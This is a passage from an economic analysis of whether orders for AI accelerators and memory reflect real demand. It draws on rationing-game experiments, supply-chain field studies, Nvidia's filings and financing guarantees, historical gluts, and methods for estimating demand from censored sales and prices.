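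People inflate their orders less than the rationing game predicts. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Chen, Su and Zhao, 2012), participants played a game in which two buyers split limited supply in proportion to their orders, and were paid according to their results. They ordered more than they needed, but the excess was much smaller than in the Nash equilibrium.

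Chen and colleagues explained the gap with a model in which people make mistakes, make more harmful mistakes less often, and expect others to make mistakes too. In the example with exactly 100 units, suppose each buyer can order only 80, 120 or 160. A perfectly calculating buyer always orders 160, because that brings the most units whatever the other buyer orders. If the probability of each order is instead proportional to e^(u/10), where u is the number of units the buyer expects to receive, about 11% of buyers order 80, 29% order 120 and 60% order 160. The average order is 139, so buyers inflate their orders by about three-quarters as much as the theory predicts.

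Participants moved closer to the calculated optimum as they repeated the game, but didn't necessarily reach it. Large accelerator buyers may calculate better than the participants because they have specialist procurement staff and more at stake. But they have had only a few years of practice with this shortage, and each round of ordering takes months.

In *Decision Bias in Capacity Allocation Games with Uncertain Demand*, Chen and Zhao (2015) ran a version of the game in which buyers didn't know their own demand in advance, and found that the theory also overstates how often people order truthfully. An analyst therefore can't correct an order book just by scaling down the inflation that the theory predicts.

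Some people over-order even when they can't gain from it. Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, used the Beer Game, in which four players run successive stages of a supply chain and each orders from the next. Customer demand was constant, and every player knew it. Supply was unlimited, and players didn't compete for stock. Even so, 22% of the participants placed orders more than 25% above demand.

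Earlier Beer Game players had also ordered erratically, and Lee and colleagues suggested that they might have been reacting rationally to uncertain demand. Sterman and Dogan's experiment removed that uncertainty. When they fitted a model of ordering to the data, they found strong signs that players, especially those with the most extreme orders, wanted more stock and placed phantom orders when supply seemed scarce. Sterman and Dogan suggested that the stress of late deliveries and growing backlogs triggers an impulse to hoard, but the ordering data alone can't confirm that.

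If 22% of accelerator buyers behaved this way, a group of five would have a 71% chance of including at least one of them. With so few buyers, one firm's panic could distort the order book, whereas the effect would be more predictable among hundreds. A company's purchasing process may restrain an anxious manager, but a chief executive who shares that anxiety can override it.

### Ordering early instead of ordering more

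For two decades there was little field evidence for the rationing game. Bray and colleagues reviewed the usual examples and found mostly anecdotes. Hewlett-Packard's managers, for instance, couldn't tell whether resellers placed large orders to meet real demand or to get a better allocation. A study of a Spanish supermarket had looked for gaming and concluded it was probably insignificant.

Bray and colleagues examined a large Chinese supermarket chain in which 73 stores order from one distribution centre. Their data cover seven types of goods, such as detergent and drinks, over 1,370 days. Store staff can see how much stock the centre has left. The centre handles orders on a first-come, first-served basis and almost always fills them completely or not at all, so a store gains nothing by exaggerating its order.

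Stores tried to get around rationing by ordering sooner. The chance that a store ordered a product was 12.8% on days when the centre's stock of it was in its lowest tenth, about a third higher than the 9.6% on other days. The stores had good reason to worry, because the centre filled only 36% of orders on low-stock days, compared with 95% on other days.

High sales could produce the same pattern by emptying the centre and the stores at once. Bray and colleagues therefore controlled for prices and for past, current and later sales, in 16 combinations. In all 16, stores were more likely to order when the centre's stock was lowest, by 2.3 to 4.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger for products that the centre rationed more often. Two store managers confirmed in interviews that their staff watched the centre's stock and ordered ahead of shortages. The managers considered this part of the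 job.

Bray and colleagues compare the rush to order before a shortage to a bank run. In a simplified version of their model, 70 stores each keep one unit while the distribution centre has plenty. When the centre's stock falls to 140 units, every store orders two more at the same time, which empties it. These orders are honest, because each store wants to hold more when it fears that the centre will run out.

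The centre's first-come, first-served rule is close to the one Jensen Huang says Nvidia follows. If his account is right, accelerator buyers gain more from ordering early than from ordering too much. Their orders could then reflect what they really want and still mislead a forecaster. Suppose a buyer wants 100 accelerators this year and 100 next year, and orders all 200 now. A forecaster who takes the 200 as one year's needs will estimate twice the buyer's actual annual demand.

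Bray and colleagues also suggested hiding the centre's stock level from stores, contrary to Lee and colleagues' advice to share it. They simulated stores that couldn't see the stock and found that runs had made orders and shipments 6% to 19% more variable relative to demand, depending on the measure. Sharing stock levels still makes sense when buyers fear a shortage that doesn't exist, but publishing the size of a real shortage may bring in more orders.

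Groceries are a weak guide to the size of the effect in accelerators. A supermarket can reorder within days and usually has a substitute on the shelf, while an accelerator buyer that loses its place in line may wait months. That should make early ordering more attractive for accelerator buyers, although the high price of accelerators and the risk that a new generation will replace them make it less attractive.

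### Repeated dealing and lost trust

Chipmaking equipment is a closer comparison. *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) followed 3,031 orders from one of the world's largest chipmakers to 78 equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. The average machine cost about $1.4 million, and the chipmaker bought each type from a single supplier.

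The chipmaker gave its suppliers forecasts, known as soft orders, up to two years or more ahead. It usually placed a firm order only three to six months before delivery, and it could cancel the soft order at any time until then. Only 53.2% of soft orders became firm. Some of the rest fell through because the technology boom ended during the study and the chipmaker needed fewer machines. Suppliers couldn't tell this drop in demand from deliberate inflation, because the chipmaker could always say that its needs had changed.

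The suppliers delivered later when the chipmaker had recently cancelled more orders or moved more delivery dates. Cancellations had a larger effect when the equipment industry was busy. The chipmaker cancelled more of its orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues interpret this as tit-for-tat, in which each side punishes the other for failing to cooperate. Ordinary caution would cause much the same delays, since a supplier that doubts a forecast has good reason to wait before starting work.

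The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The paper reports that a week of past lateness raises the chance of cancellation by 19 percentage points. But that figure comes from a coefficient of 0.190 in a logit model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and the paper measures lateness in months, not weeks. At the average cancellation rate, the coefficient implies that a month of lateness raises the chance of cancellation by about 5 percentage points.

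*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) estimated that suppliers acted as though a cancellation cost them about twice as much as a delay, and holding inventory about three times as much as a delay. If we count only cancellation and delay, and treat each as a fixed sum, a supplier should start early only if the chance of a firm order is above two-thirds. A conversion rate of 53.2% is well below that. Unreliable forecasts can therefore make a shortage worse, because suppliers start later even on machines the buyer needs.

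Repeated dealing can also keep buyers honest. *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) found that truthful forecasts are more likely when the industry is stable, when firms value long relationships, and when exaggeration is fairly easy to detect.

The first example shows why these conditions matter. By ordering 120 instead of 80, A gains 10 units once. Suppose the seller punishes A, if caught, by giving it 5 fewer units in every later quarter, and A values each quarter's units at 90% of the previous quarter's. Being caught then loses A the equivalent of 5 × 0.9/0.1 = 45 units now, far more than it gained. If the seller has only a 20% chance of catching A, the expected loss is 9 units, so A gains by inflating its order. If the industry changes so fast that A values each quarter's units at only 60% of the previous quarter's, A loses just 7.5 units even if it is certain to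 be caught, which is less than it gained.

### A few very large buyers

The accelerator market only partly meets Ren's conditions. Buyers expect to need Nvidia for years, but demand and products change quickly. Inflated orders are easier to detect than they were for the equipment suppliers, because a large data centre takes a long time to build and outsiders can see it. An order far larger than a buyer's buildings could hold would look suspicious, though the buyer could say it plans to build or rent more space.

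Bargaining power also differs. Terwiesch and colleagues studied a chipmaker that was a dominant buyer and could cancel orders freely, while Nvidia is a dominant seller that can make customers wait. Accelerator buyers therefore probably cancel a smaller share of their orders than that chipmaker did. The chipmaker's position is closer to that of TSMC with its toolmakers. A toolmaker that has seen large customers cancel before might reasonably hesitate to expand as fast as TSMC's forecasts imply.

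Having few buyers also weakens the incentive to inflate orders in the rationing game. A large buyer's extra units noticeably increase total orders, so each unit it has already ordered secures less of the supply. Suppose supply in a shortage is 50 units per buyer, the chance of a shortage is 80%, and the costs are the same as before. Each buyer orders 200 units in a market with two buyers, 320 in a market with five, and 395 in a market with 73. This pattern holds only if the buyers are of similar size and the seller divides supply in proportion to orders.

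The cost of surplus units matters at least as much. If a surplus unit costs a buyer $20,000 instead of $10,000, each of the two buyers orders 100 instead of 200. Prepayment and limits on cancellation raise this cost. A strong rental market lowers it, because a cloud company with too many accelerators can rent them out. But the shortage may end for every buyer at about the same time, and rents would then fall just as the surplus arrived. A buyer that judges the risk by today's rents will order too much.

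## Checking whether an order book reflects real demand

An analyst can't see why a buyer placed an order, but can examine the contract, the funding and the site where the chips will be installed. Six questions cover most of this.

| Question | Bad sign |
|---|---|
| Can the buyer cancel? | The order is only a letter of intent, or the buyer can withdraw without penalty until shortly before delivery |
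| Has the buyer prepaid? | The deposit is much smaller than a plausible fall in price |
| Does the same need appear elsewhere? | Several suppliers or several tiers count one customer's project |
| Do the chips go into use on arrival? | Chips wait in storage, or the buyer has no building with power for them |
| Who finances the buyer? | The seller lends the money, guarantees the rent or promises to buy the output |
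| Does end-user revenue support the order? | The buyer can pay only if investors keep supplying new capital |

An order deserves less weight if the buyer seems unable to pay for it, but that doesn't prove the buyer is exaggerating its needs. A young company may need every chip it has ordered and still lack the money to buy them.

### Cancellation and prepayment

On Nvidia's earnings call for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" in China because of geopolitics and growing competition there (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). Sales of the H20, the main GPU Nvidia was then offering China, were only about $50 million that quarter, according to VectorShift.

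A deposit makes an order more believable, but how much more depends on the price of the product. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $100 per unit and puts down $20. If the market price then falls to $50, completing the purchase costs another $80, while buying elsewhere costs $50. The buyer saves $30 by giving up its deposit. If the lost deposit is the only penalty, the buyer has a reason to complete the purchase only when

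deposit > contract price − market price

Memory prices can fall a long way. Suppose a buyer signed for DDR5 chips at the September 2026 price of $48 and the price then returned to the $8.70 of October 2025. The buyer would save money by forfeiting its deposit and buying at the new price, unless the deposit was more than about 82% of the contract price. The supplier could also sue, but it may prefer to renegotiate if it wants the customer's next order.

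Nvidia's customers prepay very little. In its filing for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $2.8 billion in customer advances, less than three days of sales. It had taken in $15.6 billion of advances over the half-year, about 9% of revenue, and had already delivered against most of them. Payment is normally due shortly after delivery, though Nvidia gives some customers with strong credit between 90 days and a year. Customers owed it $63 billion at the end of July, or 60 days of sales. Tunguz (2026), an investor who reads the accounts sceptically, points out that the figure had been 45 days. The longer terms went to the customers most likely to pay, so they are not a sign of distress, but they make ordering early less expensive for those customers.

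Memory makers ask for more commitment. Their agreements run for several years and can include a fixed volume, a minimum price or a prepayment. A fixed volume protects the maker only if the maker can enforce it, and a minimum price gives the buyer more reason to leave when the market price falls below it. SK hynix has signed agreements for just over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity and has received requests for more than twice its supply. If both figures refer to the same years, only about a quarter of the requested volume is under contract, and that quarter is much better evidence of demand than the rest.

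Even a signed agreement may be partly optional. Nvidia wrote in its July filing that it can sometimes cancel, reschedule or adjust its supply agreements before it places firm orders, possibly at a cost. An analyst needs to know how much of an agreement the buyer has turned into firm orders, but neither side usually publishes that figure.

### OpenAI's letters to the memory makers

In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK hynix for its Stargate data-centre programme. They set a target of up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output. A letter of intent normally commits neither side to a purchase, although many accounts described OpenAI as having secured this supply.

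The amount was also implausibly large for one customer. At 900,000 a month, OpenAI would receive 10.8 million wafers a year, nearly twice what the whole industry was using for HBM in 2026. On the earlier estimates, one wafer holds enough HBM for 2.5 Rubins. Each Rubin needs about three-quarters of a wafer once the ordinary DRAM for the host processors is included. At that rate, 10.8 million wafers would equip about 14 million Rubins. Those Rubins would need nearly 29 gigawatts of power at 2 kilowatts each, while Stargate's announced goal was 10 gigawatts over several years.

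The letters can't have become firm orders for the full amount unless OpenAI displaced almost every other large customer. If Samsung and SK hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, 900,000 wafers a month is 57% of their combined output. A year later, all of SK hynix's signed agreements covered only about half of its capacity, and Samsung was negotiating long-term contracts with ten more buyers. Nvidia had also made very large commitments to both companies. OpenAI may still have placed a smaller order, or may receive much of the memory inside accelerators that other companies buy. The 900,000 figure is best treated as a statement of ambition and left out of a demand forecast.

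Letters like these can still affect the market, because a phone maker that believes 40% of the world's DRAM is already taken has good reason to order early.

### Counting the same need twice

Suppose an AI developer signs a $10 billion contract with a large cloud company. The cloud company doesn't have enough capacity, so it signs a $10 billion contract with a neocloud, a smaller company that specialises in renting out accelerators. The neocloud orders $6 billion of accelerators from Nvidia, which orders $1.5 billion of parts. The four order books add up to $27.5 billion, but the developer will pay only $10 billion. Every order is genuine, but all of them would disappear if the developer withdrew.

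Cloud companies' backlogs can count the same demand more than once. On its August 2026 call, Nvidia (2026) cited a cloud industry backlog of more than $2 trillion as evidence of demand. *AI需求仍在狂飙！英伟达最新披露* (卜淑情, 2026) reported from Nvidia's disclosures that Anthropic alone had signed contracts worth more than $180 billion with several cloud companies and neoclouds, for 2.6 gigawatts of computing through 2028. According to a headline beside that report, Nscale, a neocloud, had $103 billion in contracts, 85% of it from Microsoft and Anthropic. If Microsoft is renting from Nscale to serve its own cloud customers, the same computing may appear in both companies' backlogs.

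Nvidia's filing shows how hard it is to trace demand through the tiers of buyers. Nvidia estimates that a meaningful amount of its revenue came indirectly from one AI research company that rents from Nvidia's customers, but Nvidia's accounts record that revenue as sales to cloud companies and server makers.

An analyst should count demand at only one tier, because adding tiers together double counts and gives a total with no clear meaning. Contracts with AI developers are best for estimating how much computing those developers want, and orders for finished accelerators are best for predicting Nvidia's sales.

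TSMC questions its customers' customers, which can help reveal duplicate orders because it makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. If a cloud company orders from both Nvidia and AMD for one building, each designer sees a normal order, but TSMC may notice that the two orders together exceed what the building can hold. Its checks are less effective when three cloud companies each build a site for the same tenant. All three sites are real and TSMC can count the racks in each, so the duplication becomes visible only when the tenant chooses one.

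TSMC has a strong incentive to judge real demand correctly, since it would pay for the idle factories. But it too hears from people who want more chips, and consulting more of them doesn't remove a bias they all share.

### Whether chips go into use

According to VectorShift's summary of the call, Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that the clouds were sold out and that its installed GPUs, including two older generations, were fully utilised. The claim about older chips is more informative, because buyers who had ordered far too much would probably retire or idle their oldest chips first. But Nvidia was describing its customers' equipment, and "fully utilised" may mean only that someone was renting it. If a developer rents 10,000 accelerators and keeps 6,000 of them busy, the cloud company still sees all 10,000 as in use.

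Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a late 2025 interview that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Unused chips like these raise doubts about the timing of orders more than about the need for them. The buyer wants the computing, but it has ordered chips sooner than it can use them and will probably slow its later orders while it catches up.

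Outsiders can test a large order by checking whether the buyer is adding enough power to run it. Nvidia announced in August that Amazon Web Services would deploy another 2 million GPUs over eight quarters, or 250,000 a quarter. If each GPU needs 2 kilowatts, Amazon has to add about half a gigawatt of power every quarter for these GPUs alone. Satellite images, grid connections and building permits can show whether a company is on that schedule. An order that needs twice the power a buyer is adding should be counted at about half its size, unless the buyer has rented space elsewhere.

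### Who finances the buyer

Large cloud companies account for just over half of Nvidia's data-centre sales, and most of them can pay from the profits of other businesses. The rest comes from neoclouds, AI developers, governments and ordinary companies. Sales to this second group grew 25% between the quarters ending in April and July 2026, compared with 13% for the large cloud companies, and made up 59% of the increase in data-centre sales. Nvidia says that the AI clouds and AI developers in this group often can't get long leases or cheap loans by themselves, and it has started to help them.

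Its largest promise of help concerns a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI will rent space for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment from SB Energy. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments. According to the filing:

- The guarantees take effect in nine stages as the buildings open, beginning in the fiscal year that ends in January 2029.
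- Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways, and its exposure shrinks over each 20-year lease.
- The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.
- In return, the campus will use Nvidia equipment almost exclusively.

Kress added that the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). By then Nvidia's guarantees had reached $118 billion, as International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reported. If the OpenAI cap was still $105 billion, the other guarantees had grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months. The $118 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia had paid nothing under any guarantee by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made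 No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

None of this money is an order for accelerators. A guarantee lets the tenant lease on better terms than its own credit would allow, so it works more like a discount. OpenAI may really want 4.25 gigawatts with Nvidia's backing and much less without it. A forecast that includes the campus should assume that Nvidia's support continues, and shouldn't count the campus's chips until the buildings can hold them.

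A second arrangement bears more directly on current orders. Nvidia has promised $36 billion to AI clouds that buy its systems, typically over six years. Nvidia will rent the computing if a cloud can't find other customers for it. The cloud may take a better-paying customer at any time, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. This is close to the worst answer on the list, because the seller has agreed to stand in for the buyer's customers. But the sum is small next to Nvidia's revenue, which should be about $424 billion for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 if the company meets its latest forecast. Even if every dollar of the $36 billion had led to a dollar of purchases in that year, it would account for less than 9% of revenue.

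Outside estimates are higher. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia had put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds. According to the same report, Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, a neocloud whose stock market listing had failed. It is a clear warning when a buyer turns to its supplier after public investors decline, because the supplier, unlike those investors, profits from the purchase.

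### Whether end-user revenue covers the cost

Nvidia expected the five largest cloud companies to make nearly $800 billion of capital investments in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Spread over five years, that comes to $420 billion a year, before electricity, staff or profit. The $2 trillion backlog, also spread over five years, would bring in $400 billion a year. The comparison is very rough, because part of the investment goes into buildings that last much longer than five years and part of the backlog has nothing to do with AI. It suggests that signed contracts cover much of the cost of the buildout but leave little for profit, and that the cloud companies will need many more sales.

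Some of the customers in that backlog also depend on investors. If Anthropic's $180 billion of contracts ran for five years, they would cost it $36 billion a year. CFO Dive cited Crunchbase data showing that about a third of the world's venture funding in the second quarter of 2026 went to Anthropic. That funding shows that investors are confident enough to risk their own money, but it isn't revenue. An analyst should ask what share of a developer's computing bill its revenue covers, and how long its cash would cover the rest.

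Nvidia noted that the cloud companies' revenue growth was accelerating and their margins were expanding as new GPUs came into service. If the chips were idle, their depreciation would be lowering margins.

### What Nvidia's supply commitments measure

News reports often cite Nvidia's supply commitments as proof of demand for its chips. These commitments totaled $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to the copy of Nvidia's accounts at Boardroom Alpha, and $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. They rose to $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives $390 billion for October. The commitments grew almost eightfold over the year, while quarterly revenue doubled.

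Nvidia's supply commitments are orders it has placed with its suppliers, and they don't oblige customers to buy anything. Nvidia's July filing describes them as mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) attributes them chiefly to long-term agreements with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The commitments show how much Nvidia expects to sell, but Nvidia warns in the same filing that its demand estimates can be inaccurate and that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if they are. According to *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (Colliander, 2026), Nvidia's auditor has named this part of the accounts the hardest judgement in the audit.

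Nvidia has good reason to commit to buying more parts than it expects to need. It keeps about $75 of every $100 of sales after direct costs, so for each $100 of sales, running out of parts loses it about $75, while unused parts cost it about $25. In the ordering model of Lee and colleagues, such a firm should buy enough to meet demand with probability 75/(75 + 25), or 75%. If it could recover half the cost of unused parts, the figure would be 86%. A company that correctly follows this rule will therefore usually end up with too many parts. 卜淑情 makes the related point that large memory purchases can reflect confidence in the order book or a hedge against shortage.

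Readers can use the schedule in the July filing to calculate how much Nvidia would have to sell. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January.

| Fiscal year | Supply commitments | Sales they support, if costs are 25% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $368 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $348 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $352 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $48 billion |

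About 96% of the total falls due by January 2029. To use that much in ten quarters, Nvidia would need average sales of $107 billion a quarter, 11% more than it sold in the July quarter. If the $390 billion in October follows the same pattern, Nvidia needs to average about $166 billion a quarter over nine quarters, 44% more than it sold in the October quarter. Expensive memory explains part of the rise from 11% to 44%, because the parts in each accelerator now cost more. If costs rise to 30% of sales, average sales need to be only about 20% above the October quarter.

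Nvidia's own forecast is well above either figure. In August the company expected sales to grow about 70% in fiscal 2028 and called that outlook supply-constrained, according to StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress raised the forecast to 75% in November. The commitments are consistent with that forecast, but they can't confirm it, because Nvidia made both.

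SK hynix has said that its memory is effectively sold out through 2029. But in the July schedule, Nvidia, the largest buyer of AI memory, had committed only $6 billion for fiscal 2030, which covers most of calendar 2029, compared with $88 billion for fiscal 2029.

Press totals can mislead by combining different kinds of commitments. The figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* matches the sum of three items in Nvidia's July filing: $366 billion of commitments for its own business, $56 billion of cloud agreements and leases to support customers, and $108.5 billion of guarantees. Only about a fifth of the total is guarantees. The headline also puts the quarter's rise in supply commitments at nearly $250 billion, but the filing shows a rise of $160 billion.

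### Cisco in 2000 and 2001

Cisco's orders in 2000 would have done badly on almost every check. Parts were scarce, customers could generally cancel or reschedule, and Cisco knew that some orders were duplicates. Many buyers were young telecoms companies funded by debt and venture capital, and Cisco lent to some of them. These companies were building networks well ahead of the traffic, so what end users paid did not cover the cost.

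When capital became scarce, Cisco's sales fell 30% in one quarter, from about $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion. Cisco had committed to buying parts based on its own forecast, and it wrote off $2.2 billion, about a third of the earlier quarter's sales. A write-off of the same share of quarterly sales would cost Nvidia about $38 billion.

The checks would have shown that Cisco's order book was weak, but not when it would fail, because Cisco's customers kept paying for as long as investors kept funding them. It is also hard to separate false orders from real ones that buyers could no longer afford, since both vanished in the same months. A forecaster can see the danger without separating them, but a supplier needs the distinction when writing its contracts, because cancellation fees discourage duplicate orders but bring in nothing from a bankrupt customer.

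### The chip shortage of 2021 and 2022

Car makers, electronics firms and many others ran short of chips in 2021, and some people suspected buyers of hoarding. That September, the US Commerce Department asked producers about their capacity and backlogs, and buyers about their stocks and needs. It received more than 150 responses and published the results in January 2022. The typical buyer's stock of key chips had fallen from 40 days of use in 2019 to fewer than five. Buyers' median demand in 2021 was about 17% higher than in 2019, and chip factories were running at more than 90% of capacity.

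These answers are hard to reconcile with widespread hoarding, which would have increased buyers' stocks, because the typical buyer had almost run out. Asking both sides also helped, because buyers who exaggerated their needs would have had trouble explaining why they had so few chips in stock.

A glut followed anyway, because demand for PCs, phones and graphics cards dropped during 2022 as pandemic buying ended and prices rose. Nvidia took a charge of about $1.3 billion that summer, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. World chip sales fell by about 8% in 2023, and the memory makers lost billions of dollars. Meanwhile, some car chips stayed scarce.

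Part of the swing could have been predicted from the survey. A buyer that wants to rebuild its stock from five days to 40 has to purchase 35 extra days of chips. If it does so within a year, its orders run nearly 10% above its needs and then fall back, even if its sales never change. If it aimed for 60 days instead, the extra would be 15%. The buyers in the survey reported their low stocks truthfully, but restocking was about to push their orders above what they used.

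The survey had two other limits. It reported a median, which hides differences between products, so readers could not tell from it that PC chips would soon be plentiful while car chips would not. It also recorded demand at only one moment. Checks on financing would have found few problems, because most of the buyers were established companies that could pay their bills. An order book also could not have shown how many people would stop buying laptops.

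### Are today's orders inflated?

The main evidence that orders reflect real demand comes from the large cloud companies. They pay for most of their chips themselves, put them to use where they have electricity, and report rising revenue as they do. Nvidia reported data-centre sales of $107.6 billion for the October quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. Buyers who had ordered far more than they wanted would have started to refuse deliveries or delay payment as sales doubled. The backlog has also continued past several dates when forecasters expected it to clear.

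Those who doubt that the orders reflect real demand can point to their terms. Nvidia's customers have prepaid almost nothing, and the fastest growth comes from buyers that need outside financing, some of which Nvidia provides. Memory buyers have requested twice the available supply but signed contracts for about a quarter of what they requested. The largest contracts ultimately depend on a few AI developers, so if one of them failed, orders would fall at every level of the supply chain.

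An apparent shortage is an illusion if false or premature orders account for the whole gap between demand and supply. If reported demand is 30% above TSMC's supply of advanced chips, such orders would have to make up 23% of the total to close the gap. If it is 50% above, they would have to make up 33%. For SK hynix, which has requests for twice its supply, they would have to make up 50%. Terwiesch and colleagues found in their study of chipmaking equipment that 47% of early orders never became firm, though the study period included the end of a boom.

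Orders for chips due in the next few quarters seem unlikely to be inflated by a quarter to a third, because TSMC compares orders with data center buildings and buyers have been accepting the chips they receive. Requests for 2028 and 2029 are much less reliable. Many have no signed contract, finished building or certain funding, and inflation of 50% would not be surprising. Forecasters can reasonably take near-term orders almost at face value and count later ones only where the buyer has made a commitment that would be expensive to break.

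## Estimating unmet demand from sales and prices

Sales and prices give an estimate of demand that doesn't depend on how honestly buyers order, because buyers have to pay for what they buy but can place orders at little cost. A shortage distorts both sales and prices, but an analyst can partly correct for this.

### Sales that stop at the supply limit

Suppose weekly demand for an accelerator varies evenly between 0 and 200 units, averaging 100, and the seller has 100 units each week. In half the weeks, demand is below 100 and the seller meets all of it, selling 50 units on average. In the other half, the seller sells all 100. Average sales are therefore 75, a quarter below average demand. Statisticians call sales like these censored, because they are capped at the supply limit even when demand is higher.

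The usual correction treats the two kinds of week differently. In a week with stock left over, sales equal demand, so the analyst asks how likely that exact figure was. In a sold-out week, the analyst asks only how likely demand was to reach the limit. Multiplying the answers for all weeks gives the likelihood:

L = ∏ f(q) over weeks with stock left × ∏ [1 − F(c)] over sold-out weeks

Here q is sales, c is supply, f is the probability density of demand, and F(c) is the chance that demand is below c. The analyst chooses the demand distribution that maximizes L. In the best-known version, the Tobit model, demand follows a bell curve around its predicted value. The economist James Tobin developed it in 1958 to study household spending on durable goods.

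In the example, suppose the analyst knows that demand varies evenly from zero to some maximum M, but doesn't know M. If stock sold out in 50 of 100 weeks, the likelihood is (1/M)⁵⁰ × ((M − 100)/M)⁵⁰. It is largest at M = 200, which gives the correct average demand of 100.

That result depends on the assumed shape of the demand distribution. If the analyst assumes an exponential distribution, in which larger values become steadily rarer but have no maximum, the same sales imply average demand of 150. Both distributions fit the share of sold-out weeks almost equally well. They differ mainly above 100 units, where the seller has no records.

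The correction also assumes that supply is independent of demand, but sellers often stock more when they expect a busy week. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) gives an example in which demand is either zero or one unit per period. The log shows a demand of zero in 20% of periods and a demand of one in another 20%. In the remaining 60%, there was no stock, so demand is hidden. If the hidden periods resemble the visible ones, demand is zero half the time. If the odds of zero demand in the hidden periods can differ from those in the visible periods by a factor of up to 11, demand is zero anywhere from 25% to 75% of the time. More records of the same kind don't narrow that range.

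### When every unit sells

Sellers of the newest accelerators have had almost no weeks with stock left over. If all 100 weeks in the example sell out, the likelihood becomes ((M − 100)/M)¹⁰⁰, which keeps rising as M grows, so the method gives no best estimate. The sales then give only a lower bound on demand of 100 units a week.

*Information Limits of Multistage Inventory Control* (2026) proves a stricter result for a seller that must choose how much to stock. When sales always equal the supply limit, even unlimited records can't rule out a large loss. If each missing unit costs $20,000 and each surplus unit costs $10,000, as before, and demand could be as high as 200 units, the worst-case expected loss is at least $500,000.

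A seller can sometimes work out how much to stock from sales data alone, even if it sometimes sold out. Suppose a seller's costs make it best to stock enough to meet demand two-thirds of the time. If 100 units sold out in only a quarter of past weeks, the right stock is below 100, and the seller can find it from its sales. If they sold out in half the weeks, the right stock is above 100, but sales don't show how far above. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (2024) separates identifiable cases from unidentifiable ones in this way.

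A seller can also learn about demand by changing how much it supplies. Most methods in this field work this way, according to *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre sales more than doubled in the year to October 2026, and the company still said it was short of supply. The increase in sales greatly raised the lower bound on current demand. It doesn't show that buyers would have taken twice as much a year earlier, because demand was growing at the same time.

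### Using price movements to find the short side

For a whole market, the same problem takes the form

quantity sold = min(demand, supply)

The analyst sees one quantity and has to work out which side set it. Jaffee and Fair (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, developed four methods and tried them on housing and mortgages. Two of them use the direction of the price. A rising price suggests that demand exceeded supply, so the quantity sold equals supply. A falling price suggests that it equals demand. Another method also uses the size of the change:

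change in price = γ × (demand − supply)

If the price rises by $1 for every 20 units of excess demand, and falls at the same rate for excess supply, then a quarter with sales of 100 and a $3 price rise had demand of 160. A quarter with sales of 80 and a $1 price fall had demand of 80 and supply of 100.

Sorting quarters by price direction can bias the results, because quarters when supply happened to be low are overrepresented among those with rising prices. *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium* (Kelejian and Fair, 1974) modifies one of the directional methods so that its estimates approach the true values as the data grow. *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium* (Nelson and Maddala, 1974) derives likelihoods for four versions of the model, which differ in how closely the price follows excess demand. Free software, including the R package in R-universe's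 *Estimation Methods for Markets in Equilibrium and Disequilibrium* (2026), now fits these models and calculates the shortage.

These methods work poorly when sellers hold prices down, as Nvidia and TSMC say they do. If the seller in the example faces the same shortage of 60 units but raises its price by only $1, an analyst who still assumes 20 units per dollar will estimate a shortage of 20. If the seller doesn't change its price, the estimate is zero.

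Maddala's *Methods of Estimation for Models of Markets with Bounded Price Variation* adapts the approach to markets with price ceilings. The market clears when the price is below the ceiling, but sales at the ceiling measure only supply. The method helps when the ceiling binds some of the time, but accelerator sellers set their own ceilings, don't publish them, and have sold out in most quarters since 2023. An analyst has only about 15 quarters of data, nearly all limited by supply.

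### The price at which the ration would be enough

A buyer's virtual price is the price at which it would freely choose the quantity it was rationed to. Neary and Roberts's *The Theory of Household Behaviour under Rationing* uses virtual prices to derive rationed buyers' behaviour from their ordinary demand. Tobin and Hendrik Houthakker had studied rationing around 1950, but their main results covered only rations equal to what the buyer would have chosen anyway.

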